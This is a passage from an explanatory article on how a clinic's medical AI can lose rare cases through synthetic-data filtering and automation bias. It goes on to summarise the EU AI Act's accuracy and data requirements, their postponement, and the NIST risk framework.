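Filtering can undo this protection. Developers often discard artificial examples that look wrong, but a hospital can compare them only with its own patients. Qiao and colleagues prove that if the filter always favours examples close to one local target, the spread shrinks towards zero even when the program keeps all the earlier data. A letter about a disease the hospital has never seen might look like an error and be discarded first. The researchers suggest that institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their raw data. In their experiments, this reduced the loss of variety. Their proof covers only bell curves and a simplified filter, so it doesn't show how quickly a real language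 model would lose rare cases.

The clinic can reduce the risk by keeping the original letters and recording whether a person or the model chose each queue. For training, it should prefer labels from doctors who had not seen the model's suggestion, because automation bias can lead doctors to approve the model's errors.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which can include some medical software. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, the supplier must state the accuracy and how it was measured. The article sets no numerical minimum, and a supplier might state only an average, such as 97.1 per cent, so a buyer should ask for the results on rare cases as well.

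Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. According to Better Regulation's summary, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce feedback loops from biased outputs in systems that keep learning after release.

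These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The clinic's date would depend on which legal category its system falls into.

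In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework recommends measuring performance under conditions similar to actual use and having a way to switch off a system that doesn't perform as intended. It doesn't set an error rate for rare cases either, so the clinic would still have to choose its own.
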